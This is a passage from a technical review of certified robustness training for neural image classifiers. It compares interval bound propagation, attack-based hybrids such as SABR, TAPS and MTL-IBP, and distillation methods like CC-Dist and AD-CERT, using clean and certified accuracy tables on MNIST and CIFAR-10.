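### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

At the larger radii, training with IBP worked better than training with the convex relaxation, even though the relaxation's tighter bound on the worst loss penalises a network less for errors it would never make and so ought to be a better training target. When Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks with the convex relaxation for radius 0.3, the best had 86.48% clean and 73.08% certified accuracy, against 98.34% and 91.95% with IBP. IBP's larger network explains only part of this gap, as IBP also did much better when the networks were the same size. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the convex relaxation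 had the higher certified accuracy, even though its figure came from its own, possibly looser, bounds and Gowal and colleagues had checked their own network with a solver.

One explanation, from Lee and colleagues in 2021, is that tighter relaxations give a less smooth loss. Training follows the gradient in small steps, which works well only if the gradient at one point predicts how the loss changes a short distance away. When the loss is jagged, these steps can fail to reduce it, even if its values are closer to the true worst-case loss.

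In 2022, Jovanović and colleagues identified two further obstacles, discontinuity and sensitivity. Some linear relaxations bound an unstable ReLU from below with either the line z = 0 or the line z = ẑ, whichever fits the neuron's interval better. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound on the final scores jump. Sensitivity means that small changes in the weights can alter the bound greatly even without a jump, because the bound depends on the weights in a complicated way. Interval bounds have both problems to a lesser degree. They are built from sums, absolute values and ReLUs, so they change continuously with the weights.

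According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Mao and colleagues showed in an earlier paper that IBP training tightens the bounds of the finished network, and that training on other relaxations does not. A bound that starts out loose may therefore end up more useful than one that starts out tight, because training changes the network to fit it.

If tight relaxations train worse than intervals only because they are harder to optimise, a smoother version of one should beat intervals. Balauca and colleagues tried to remove the obstacles to optimisation in 2024, but Mao and colleagues still described intervals as the most effective approximation for training in 2025. However, CROWN-IBP performed much better than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 once Kaulen and colleagues had tuned both. Tighter bounds seem to help only at small radii, where intervals are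 not yet very wide, and only in combination with IBP.

### MNIST from 2018 to 2026

On MNIST, certified training now reduces clean accuracy very little. The table lists the results as first published. SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT all combine interval bounds with attacks, and AD-CERT also trains the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

| Method | Clean, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Clean, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 |
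|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation, Wong and Kolter, 2017 | 98.20% | 94.18% | – | – |
| Convex relaxation, Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 98.92% | 96.33% | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 98.94% | 97.77% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 98.83% | 97.76% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| IBP, Shi and colleagues, 2021 | 98.84% | 97.95% | 97.67% | 93.10% |
| SABR, 2023 | 99.23% | 98.22% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
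| TAPS, 2023 | 99.19% | 98.39% | 97.94% | 93.62% |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 99.25% | 98.38% | 98.80% | 93.62% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.85% | 93.98% |

Most of the progress at radius 0.3 came in 2018. Besides the convex relaxation, the main competitor to IBP that year was a method by Xiao and colleagues, which trained networks to have few unstable neurons and then ran an exact solver. It reached 97.33% clean and 80.68% certified accuracy. IBP improved clean accuracy by one point and certified accuracy by more than eleven. Gowal and colleagues got this result by training at radius 0.4 and testing at 0.3, and the same network still had 85.12% certified accuracy at 0.4. They likewise trained their network for radius 0.1 at 0.2.

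AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 0.25 points below the undefended CNN7's 99.50% at radius 0.1 and 0.65 points below it at 0.3, or 25 and 65 test images. For the 2018 IBP networks, the gaps were 0.56 and 1.16 points. Later work has closed about 55% of the gap at 0.1 and 44% at 0.3, while certified accuracy rose at both radii. Some of this improvement comes from a better architecture, since the undefended networks in the 2018 experiments reached only 99.35%.

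At radius 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 93.98% is slightly higher than the 93.83% that the PGD-trained CNN7 scored under AutoAttack. The certified network is therefore robust on at least 15 more test images than the PGD-trained network it was trained to imitate. The EDAC-trained CNN7 scored 95.02% under attack, so its true robust accuracy may be up to about one point higher than AD-CERT's certified accuracy. At radius 0.1, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 98.53% is about 0.4 points below the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks under attack.

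A better verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 0.3 by at most 0.66 points, because the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on its certified accuracy, is 94.64%. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for ℓ∞ perturbations, achieves similar results without ReLUs. Its clean and certified accuracies are 99.01% and 98.14% at 0.1, and 98.46% and 93.40% at 0.3.

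The ranking of the newest methods means little. When Mao and colleagues retrained TAPS with better settings, its certified accuracy rose to 98.52% at 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3, one and three images behind AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned plain IBP, which is eight years older than AD-CERT, and reached 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy at 0.3. That is two more certified images than AD-CERT, although AD-CERT classifies 33 more unaltered images correctly. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached a performance barrier on this benchmark, because tuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach nearly the same combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They advise treating further small gains on it with caution.

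MNIST is an unusually favourable case. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, and Wong and Kolter note that rounding them to one or the other is already a reasonable defence. A black pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0. Rounding does not suit pictures with many shades of grey. Wong and Kolter also trained their network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same 28×28 format. With the same architecture and a radius of 0.1, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 points on MNIST, from 98.93% to 98.20%, and by 12.37 points on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.64% to 78.27%.

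## Combining attacks with interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255

IBP lowers clean accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. After Mao and colleagues retuned IBP for radius 2/255, a CNN7 trained with it classified 67.49% of unaltered test images correctly and had 55.99% certified accuracy. The undefended CNN7 reached 91.27% clean accuracy, so the gap was 23.78 percentage points. By 2026, the two best methods had gaps of about 10 and 12 points and higher certified accuracy than IBP. Like most successful methods since 2020, they train on a combination of attacks and interval bounds and prove robustness only after training.

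### A loss between two bounds

The worst loss within the radius lies between the loss on an attacked image, x_adv, and the IBP loss:

L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP(x, y)

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side and IBP the right-hand side. The combined methods minimise a loss between the two. This loss is usually not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value no longer certifies an image. A verifier can still certify images for the trained network because it doesn't rely on the training loss.

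Branch-and-bound verification makes this practical because it can prove robustness where intervals are too loose. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but both IBP and the convex relaxation give wider bounds. A branch-and-bound verifier considers x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. When x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and the output is x − x = 0. When x < 0, both are off and the output is 0 − 0 = 0. These cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved that the output is always 0. A network that needs only a few such splits per image can be verified without tight intervals.

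Certifying a network trained this way can take much longer than training it. The verification procedure in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* sets aside misclassified images and runs AutoAttack on the rest. If the attack fails on an image, the procedure tries increasingly precise but slower verifiers, starting with interval bounds and ending with up to 400 seconds of branch and bound. For one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, training took about seven hours on part of a graphics processor, and certification took about three days.

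### COLT and other early combinations

Balunović and Vechev's COLT, published in 2020, extends the attack from the image to the network's hidden layers. Training starts with ordinary attacks on the image. COLT then freezes the first layer and calculates a simple geometric region containing every output that the layer can produce under an allowed perturbation. It searches that region for the point that causes the highest loss and trains the remaining layers on it. It repeats this with the first two layers frozen, then the first three, and so on.

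The region also contains points that no perturbed image can produce. A verifier using the same kind of region cannot exclude these points, so one misclassified point among them can block a proof. COLT trains the later layers to classify such points correctly, which removes some of these obstacles. It also constrains the network less than IBP does, because it searches for a single high-loss point instead of bounding the loss over the whole region.

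COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy at 2/255. CROWN-IBP, the best earlier method at this radius, had 71.52% and 53.97%, so COLT gained more than six points on both measures. No later method has made such a large advance here.

IBP-R, a 2022 method by De Palma and others, trains on ordinary attacks and adds a penalty for neurons that would be difficult to verify. In the convex relaxation, an unstable ReLU with input limits ℓ < 0 and u > 0 becomes a triangle of area

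½ · u · |ℓ|

The penalty sums u · |ℓ| over the unstable neurons, where ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds that IBP computes. It is zero for a neuron that stays on or off under every allowed perturbation and small for one that barely crosses zero. IBP-R also attacks over a larger region than the one it must certify. It reached 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy, close to COLT's results, without training layer by layer.

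Combining an attack with interval bounds does not always improve results. AdvIBP, by Fan and Li in 2021, used a specialised procedure to optimise the sum of the attack and IBP losses. It reached 59.39% clean and 48.34% certified accuracy, worse than IBP alone. Three years later, a weighted sum of the same two losses did far better, using a carefully chosen weight and the initialisation and regularisation that Shi and colleagues had developed for IBP.

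### SABR: small boxes around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed carrying a much smaller box through the network than IBP does, placed where the loss is likely to be highest. Their method, SABR, has three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a perturbed image x_adv with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and move x_adv just far enough towards the original image that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the allowed region.
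3. Carry that box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

One CIFAR-10 network trained with SABR used λ = 0.05, which made its boxes one-twentieth as wide as IBP's. If the attack raised a pixel value by the full 2/255, SABR would pull the value back to 1.9/255 above the original, and the box would cover increases from 1.8/255 to 2/255. IBP's box would run from a decrease of 2/255 to an increase of 2/255.

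By the end of the network, the difference in width is usually much more than twentyfold. An affine layer widens a box in proportion to its size, but a ReLU can reduce a narrow box to zero width. If a neuron's input is centred on −1 with half-width 0.5, it stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so the output is always zero. With half-width 2, the input runs from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues proved that when inputs are more often negative than positive, as in trained networks, the output width on average grows faster than the input width. This effect compounds over several layers.

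SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy. On the same architecture, its clean accuracy was 12.4 points higher and its certified accuracy 10.0 points higher than Shi and colleagues' IBP results. It exceeded COLT by only 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 2.3 points in certified accuracy.

Measurements inside the networks help explain the gain over IBP. The first column below gives the average share of neurons that are on for an image, and the second gives the share that interval bounds cannot prove to be always on or always off within the radius.

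| Training method | On for an individual image | Unstable within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

A SABR network uses almost as many of its neurons as an adversarially trained (PGD) one, but far fewer of them are unstable. The 65.5% figure for unstable neurons in the PGD network is an overestimate, because loose interval bounds count some stable neurons as unstable. The comparison is still consistent with the accuracies, since IBP training turns off neurons that SABR and PGD training keep in use.

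Müller and colleagues also compared the directions in which different losses push the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between the training loss and the ordinary loss on unaltered images was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. A training step that makes the network easier to certify is therefore less likely to undo what it has learned about unaltered images under SABR than under IBP.

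### TAPS: a network in two parts

Interval errors grow with every layer, so another way to limit them is to stop using intervals partway through the network. TAPS (Mao et al., 2023) splits the network in two. IBP carries a box through the first part, then a PGD attack searches that box for the most damaging input to the second part, and training uses the loss at that point. The intervals overestimate the effect of perturbations in the first part, while the attack underestimates it in the second, so the two errors partly cancel.

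COLT also attacks an intermediate layer, but it freezes everything before that layer, while TAPS trains both parts of the network together by passing gradients from the attack back to the box. TAPS also runs a separate attack for each class, because a certificate requires the correct class to score higher than every other class. On CIFAR-10, TAPS therefore takes many more attack steps per image than SABR, although each step runs through only the second part of the network.

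TAPS alone reached 75.09% clean accuracy, which is below COLT's, and 61.56% certified accuracy. STAPS, which starts TAPS from SABR's small box instead of the full one, reached 79.76% clean and 62.98% certified accuracy, only 0.52 and 0.14 points above SABR. At this radius, most of STAPS's benefit seems to come from the small box.

### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether any of this machinery was necessary. They suggested that what matters is being able to adjust the loss smoothly between the attack and IBP. They call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient α, between 0 and 1, controls it in the following way:

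- at α = 0 the loss equals the attack loss
- at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss
- in between it rises continuously with α and never leaves the range between the two

SABR meets this definition, with λ as the coefficient. To test the idea, De Palma and colleagues built three of the simplest expressive losses they could. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

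L_Exp = L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

CC-IBP takes the average one step earlier, before calculating the loss. If z_adv holds the correct class's leads over its rivals on the attacked image, and z_IBP holds the lower bounds on those leads from IBP, the loss uses the mixture

(1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_IBP

The same α therefore has a different effect in each method. Suppose there are two classes, the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20. With α = 0.01, the combined loss is about 0.70 for MTL-IBP, 0.59 for CC-IBP and 0.52 for Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP needs a larger α to give the interval bounds the same influence.

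MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP reached clean accuracies of 80.11%, 80.09% and 80.61%, and certified accuracies of 63.24%, 63.78% and 61.65%, respectively. CC-IBP used a much simpler loss than STAPS and beat it on both measures, though by less than a percentage point.

De Palma, following the settings of the earlier experiments, let the training attack change pixels by up to 4.2/255, which is 2.1 times the radius to be certified. The attack can therefore find a higher loss than any perturbation within 2/255, so the attack loss is not quite a lower bound on the worst-case loss at that radius. Training against the wider attack encourages extra robustness without widening the intervals.

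### What happens as α falls

Lowering α reduces the influence of the interval bounds. Three CNN7 results show roughly what this does to accuracy:

| α | Training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBP, retuned by Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 0.004 | MTL-IBP, mean of four runs by De Palma | 79.87% | 63.21% |
| 0 | PGD, De Palma | 88.23% | 1.2% |

The rows come from separately tuned experiments, and the certified accuracy in the last row was measured on only 500 images. But the pattern matches the finer sweep by De Palma and colleagues, who trained networks at many values of α and tested each on 1,000 images. Clean accuracy rose steadily as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly and branch and bound could still prove most of them robust. Below a certain α, the bounds became too loose even for branch and bound, and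 certified accuracy fell.

At 2/255, the best compromises used an α of about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP, which was extremely sensitive to the exact value. A weight of less than 1% on the IBP loss is enough to make a network verifiable because that loss is very large when the intervals are unconstrained.

The best λ for SABR also depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues varied λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and certified each network with three methods. At λ = 1, which is ordinary IBP training, the methods gave almost the same certified accuracy. As λ fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly with plain intervals and more slowly with a linear relaxation. Only branch and bound certified more images, until the boxes became too small. Without better verifiers, researchers would have gained little from relaxing the intervals during training.

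### Is the best loss the most accurate one?

The developers of SABR and TAPS attributed their gains to losses that approximate the true worst-case loss more closely than IBP's does. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using five values of the coefficient, and kept the other 20% for validation. Because they could not compute the true worst-case loss exactly, they estimated it with branch and bound, allowing 15 seconds for each incorrect class on each of 100 images.

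At 2/255, the networks with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss had training losses above the estimate, while other networks had training losses closer to it. The estimate is itself an upper bound, so the better networks' training losses also exceeded the true worst-case loss. A closer approximation would have been lower and would have produced a worse network. This is reasonable if the training loss must both measure robustness and keep the network simple enough to verify, since an accurate measure of robustness does only the first.

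The evidence for the value of expressivity itself is more mixed. Very different expressive formulas gave similar accuracies once De Palma and colleagues had tuned the coefficient. When they retrained IBP-R, which is not expressive, in the same set-up as CC-IBP, it had almost the same clean accuracy (79.55% against 79.83%) but lower certified accuracy (60.84% against 63.51%). But AD-CERT, whose loss does not meet the definition of expressivity, now has the highest certified accuracy at this radius. Being able to finely adjust the balance between attacks and intervals seems to be useful, but the exact conditions in the definition may not be.

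### CC-Dist: matching a teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate and more resistant to attack than certified ones, so they may have learned features that a certified network could use. De Palma introduced CC-Dist in February 2026 to transfer these features by knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is a CNN7 trained with ten-step PGD. The student is a second CNN7, trained with CC-IBP and an extra penalty for differing from the teacher.

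The penalty applies to the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. There are 512 of them on CIFAR-10. For feature i, let tᵢ be the teacher's value on the unaltered image and hᵢ the student's value on the attacked image, and let IBP bound the student's value between aᵢ and bᵢ. CC-Dist shrinks this interval towards hᵢ, using the same α as CC-IBP:

lower end: lᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ + α · aᵢ

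upper end: uᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ + α · bᵢ

It then penalises whichever end is further from the teacher's value:

R = Σᵢ max{ (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² }

Suppose a feature is 2 on the attacked image, IBP bounds it between 0 and 5, and the teacher's value is 1.5. With α = 0.01 the shrunken interval runs from 1.98 to 2.03. The upper end is further from 1.5, so the feature adds 0.53², or about 0.28, to the penalty. The full training loss is

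L_CC-Dist = L_CC-IBP + β · R

where β is 5 divided by the number of features. In words, the student has to classify attacked images correctly, keep its intervals under control, and give an attacked image roughly the features that the teacher gives the original.

Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP in the same set-up. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. Adding a teacher to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised their clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and their average certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points, although only MTL-IBP's certified gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Training the teacher takes about a seventh as long as training the student. The increase in verification time is larger, from an estimated 20 hours to 30.

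De Palma compared the student from the first run with its teacher:

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (PGD) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student (CC-Dist) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The student's clean accuracy is 6.68 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is 2.55 points lower.

Several variants show which parts of the method matter. Each was run only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

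| Variant | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Undefended teacher | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Student's features taken from unaltered images | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Features from an earlier layer | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Class scores instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |

An undefended teacher improved clean accuracy just as much but reduced certified accuracy to below that of CC-IBP, so the teacher's robustness matters only for certified accuracy. The interval in the penalty seems unnecessary at this radius, since matching features on unaltered images worked equally well. Matching class scores instead of features gave about half the gain in clean accuracy and almost no gain in certified accuracy.

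### AD-CERT: matching a teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, nevertheless uses the teacher's outputs. It starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the attack loss with a comparison between two sets of class probabilities: the teacher's on the unaltered image, P_t(x), and the student's on the attacked one, P_s(x_adv). The loss is

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP(x, y)

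KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The teacher does not affect the interval part of the loss, which is the same as in IBP.

The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target, whereas with ordinary labels the loss on an attacked image keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 5%, the best logit gap between them is ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9, and a larger gap increases the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* suggests that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds, but it does not test smoothness directly.

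The AD-CERT network had 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 9.46 points lower than the 88.67% of its teacher, a PGD-trained CNN7 from Mao and colleagues. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39%, 4.02 points lower than the teacher's 72.41%.

### Two accounts of CC-Dist

In each method's own published results, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 2.38 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy is 0.65 points lower. Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher, software and main settings, and evaluated them with the same verifier. They also tested RSLAD-CERT, a variant of AD-CERT that matches the teacher on unaltered images as well as attacked ones.

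| Method | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| RSLAD-CERT | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
| CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

CC-Dist kept its high clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy was 4.63 points below the average De Palma reported. Melis and colleagues say this may be because CC-Dist regularises the network too much, as it uses attacks and interval bounds both in the distillation penalty and in CC-IBP. They add that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

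The figures seem to fit too little regularisation from interval bounds better than too much. Too much usually makes a network less accurate and easier to verify, as with IBP. Here CC-Dist was the most accurate of the three, both on unaltered images and under attack, but the hardest to verify. Its certified accuracy was 10.2 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 6.2 points in De Palma's experiments and 3.2 for AD-CERT.

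Differences in the set-up could have caused this. De Palma chose the teacher by how well its students performed, while the controlled comparison used a ready-made one. The two groups also used different verifiers. De Palma mostly computed batch-normalisation statistics from attacked images, while Mao and colleagues' software is designed to use unaltered ones. The teacher is probably not the whole explanation, because using a different one in a test at 8/255 changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only about one point.

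De Palma's six runs make 64.43% a solid result for CC-Dist in its original set-up, but the controlled comparison by Melis and colleagues shows that the result does not necessarily carry over to a different set-up. That comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, so it does not establish that matching probabilities is better than matching features.

### Accuracy by year

The table lists the accuracies first published for each method and, where available, those that Mao and colleagues obtained after retuning it on CNN7. SABR and the expressive losses are dated by conference publication.

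| Year | Method | Clean, published | Certified, published | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 67.60% | 57.11% |
| 2020 | COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | – | – |
| 2021 | IBP, Shi and colleagues | 66.84% | 52.85% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 2021 | AdvIBP | 59.39% | 48.34% | – | – |
| 2022 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | – | – |
| 2023 | SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 77.86% | 63.61% |
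| 2023 | TAPS | 75.09% | 61.56% | 74.44% | 61.27% |
| 2023 | STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 77.05% | 64.21% |
| 2024 | CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | – | – |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| 2024 | Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | – | – |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59% | 64.43% | – | – |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | – | – |

Progress after COLT was slow. Between 2020 and 2024, the best published clean accuracy rose by about two points and the best certified accuracy by about three, and no single network achieved both. Doubling the width of the networks helped only a little, bringing SABR to 79.89% clean and 63.28% certified accuracy and IBP-R to 80.46% and 62.03%. SortNet, the Lipschitz-bounded network that matched the older interval methods on MNIST, reached only 67.72% and 56.94% here, similar to retuned IBP.

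Retuning SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP raised each method's certified accuracy by about one point and lowered its clean accuracy by one to three points. Small differences between these methods may therefore reflect how much clean accuracy their developers chose to trade for certified accuracy.

CC-Dist's gain is easier to interpret because its certified accuracy is almost identical to that of retuned MTL-IBP (64.43% against 64.41%), while its clean accuracy is 2.77 points higher. This closes 22% of the 12.45-point gap in clean accuracy that MTL-IBP had left. AD-CERT's gain over retuned MTL-IBP is smaller, at 0.39 points in clean accuracy and 0.67 in certified accuracy, and rests on a single published network.

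### How much of the gap remains

Starting from retuned IBP, with its gap of 23.78 points to the undefended CNN7, the share closed by CC-Dist is

(81.59 − 67.49) / (91.27 − 67.49) = 14.10 / 23.78 ≈ 59%

Certified accuracy rose by 8.44 points at the same time, so the improvement was not a trade-off. The next table applies the same calculation to other methods and also shows how far each falls below the 88.67% clean accuracy of the PGD-trained CNN7 of Mao and colleagues.

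| Method | Gap to undefended CNN7 | Share of IBP's gap closed | Gap to PGD-trained CNN7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 23.78 points | – | 21.18 points |
| COLT | 12.87 points | 46% | 10.27 points |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 12.45 points | 48% | 9.85 points |
| AD-CERT | 12.06 points | 49% | 9.46 points |
| CC-Dist | 9.68 points | 59% | 7.08 points |

COLT's figures are approximate because it predates this version of CNN7, but it had already achieved more than three quarters of CC-Dist's reduction in 2020. CC-Dist closes 51% of the gap instead of 59% if the gap is measured from CROWN-IBP's published clean accuracy of 71.52%, the highest among the older methods.

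The gap to the adversarially trained network accounts for most of the remaining loss in clean accuracy. It makes up 7.08 of CC-Dist's 9.68 points (73%) and 78% of AD-CERT's loss.

Melis and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the interval bounds are responsible. They trained students with the interval parts of the two distillation losses removed. The student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% under AutoAttack, and the one trained to match its features reached 89.52% and 73.55%. Both were about as accurate as their teacher and slightly more resistant to attack. With the interval terms restored at α = 0.01, clean accuracy fell by 9.43 points for AD-CERT and 8.48 for CC-Dist, and accuracy under attack fell by 5.24 and 3.58. A CNN7 can evidently match its teacher's accuracy, but it loses some of that accuracy when it is also trained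 to be verifiable.

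## CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255

Making a CNN7 verifiable lowers its clean accuracy far more when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 instead of 2/255, and eight years of research have recovered little of that loss. The networks with the highest certified accuracy at this radius do not use ReLUs.

### ReLU networks from 2018 to 2026

As in the 2/255 table, the retuned figures come from Mao and colleagues. The retuned figures listed for STAPS are from either TAPS or STAPS, whichever had the higher certified accuracy.

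| Year | Method | Clean, published | Certified, published | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Convex relaxation, Wong and colleagues | 28.67% | 21.78% | – | – |
| 2018 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 49.49% | 32.04% | – | – |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 33.38% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| 2021 | IBP, Shi and colleagues | 48.94% | 34.97% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 2022 | IBP-R | 52.74% | 27.55% | – | – |
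| 2023 | SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| 2023 | STAPS | 52.82% | 34.65% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| 2024 | CC-IBP | 53.71% | 35.27% | – | – |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 55.18% | 35.05% | – | – |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | – | – |

Certified accuracy reached 34.97% in 2021 and has risen by less than a percentage point since. The highest figure for a ReLU network comes from a side experiment by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). They trained MTL-IBP for 520 epochs instead of the usual 260 and got 54.68% clean and 35.95% certified accuracy, slightly above AD-CERT on both. This was a single run, and Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage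 points. The ranking of methods since 2021 is therefore mostly noise, except that IBP-R, which has no interval loss, certifies far fewer images.

Clean accuracy has improved a little more. Starting from retuned IBP, the share of the gap to the undefended CNN7 that CC-Dist closes is

(55.18 − 48.51) / (91.27 − 48.51) = 6.67 / 42.76 ≈ 16%

The same calculation gave 59% at 2/255. Even the 16% at 8/255 may be too high, because Kaulen and colleagues later tuned plain IBP to 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy. Measured against that baseline, CC-Dist closes 7% of the gap with no gain in certified accuracy. Its remaining gap is 36.09 points, of which 23.53 separate it from the PGD-trained CNN7.

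Distillation also helps less than at 2/255. In De Palma's experiments, adding a teacher to CC-IBP raised average clean accuracy from 54.13% to 55.18%. Certified accuracy rose from 34.89% to 35.05%, which is well within the variation between runs. Adding a teacher to SABR or MTL-IBP made no clear difference to either measure.

A better verifier could raise certified accuracy only slightly. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, so even a perfect verifier would add at most 0.85 points. For CC-Dist the limit is 1.35 points, compared with about six at 2/255. These networks are easy to verify but not robust on many images.

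### Teachers and students

The difference between AD-CERT's student and its teacher shows what the student gives up. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives two sets of figures for the teacher at this radius. The comparison of teachers with their students lists a teacher with 73.55% clean accuracy, while an experiment on distillation without interval bounds lists one with 78.95%. The first trained the student in the table above, so it is the right one to compare with that student:

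| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | close to 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Difference | −19.86 points | −5.30 points | |

The student lost almost four times as much clean accuracy as robust accuracy. CC-Dist shows a similar pattern. Its teacher had 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its student lost 23.03 and 4.82 points, respectively.

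Melis and colleagues chose the 73.55% teacher after training AD-CERT students with four teachers. PGD and EDAC each produced two of them, one with a short training schedule and one with a long one.

| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under attack | Student, clean | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71% | 35.93% | 53.17% | 35.95% | 35.21% |
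| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14% | 42.55% | 53.90% | 36.52% | 35.61% |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95% | 42.48% | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Clean accuracy varies by more than five points among the teachers but by less than one among the students. A student's accuracy therefore hardly depends on its teacher's, and the 19.86-point loss is the smallest of the four only because that teacher had the lowest clean accuracy. The loss is 25.46 points with the EDAC teacher trained for 240 epochs.

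### Neurons that measure distance

An ordinary neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so many small changes can combine into a large one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced this sum with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

The neuron outputs the largest difference between its inputs x and a stored pattern w, plus a constant b. It needs no ReLU because taking the largest difference is already non-linear.

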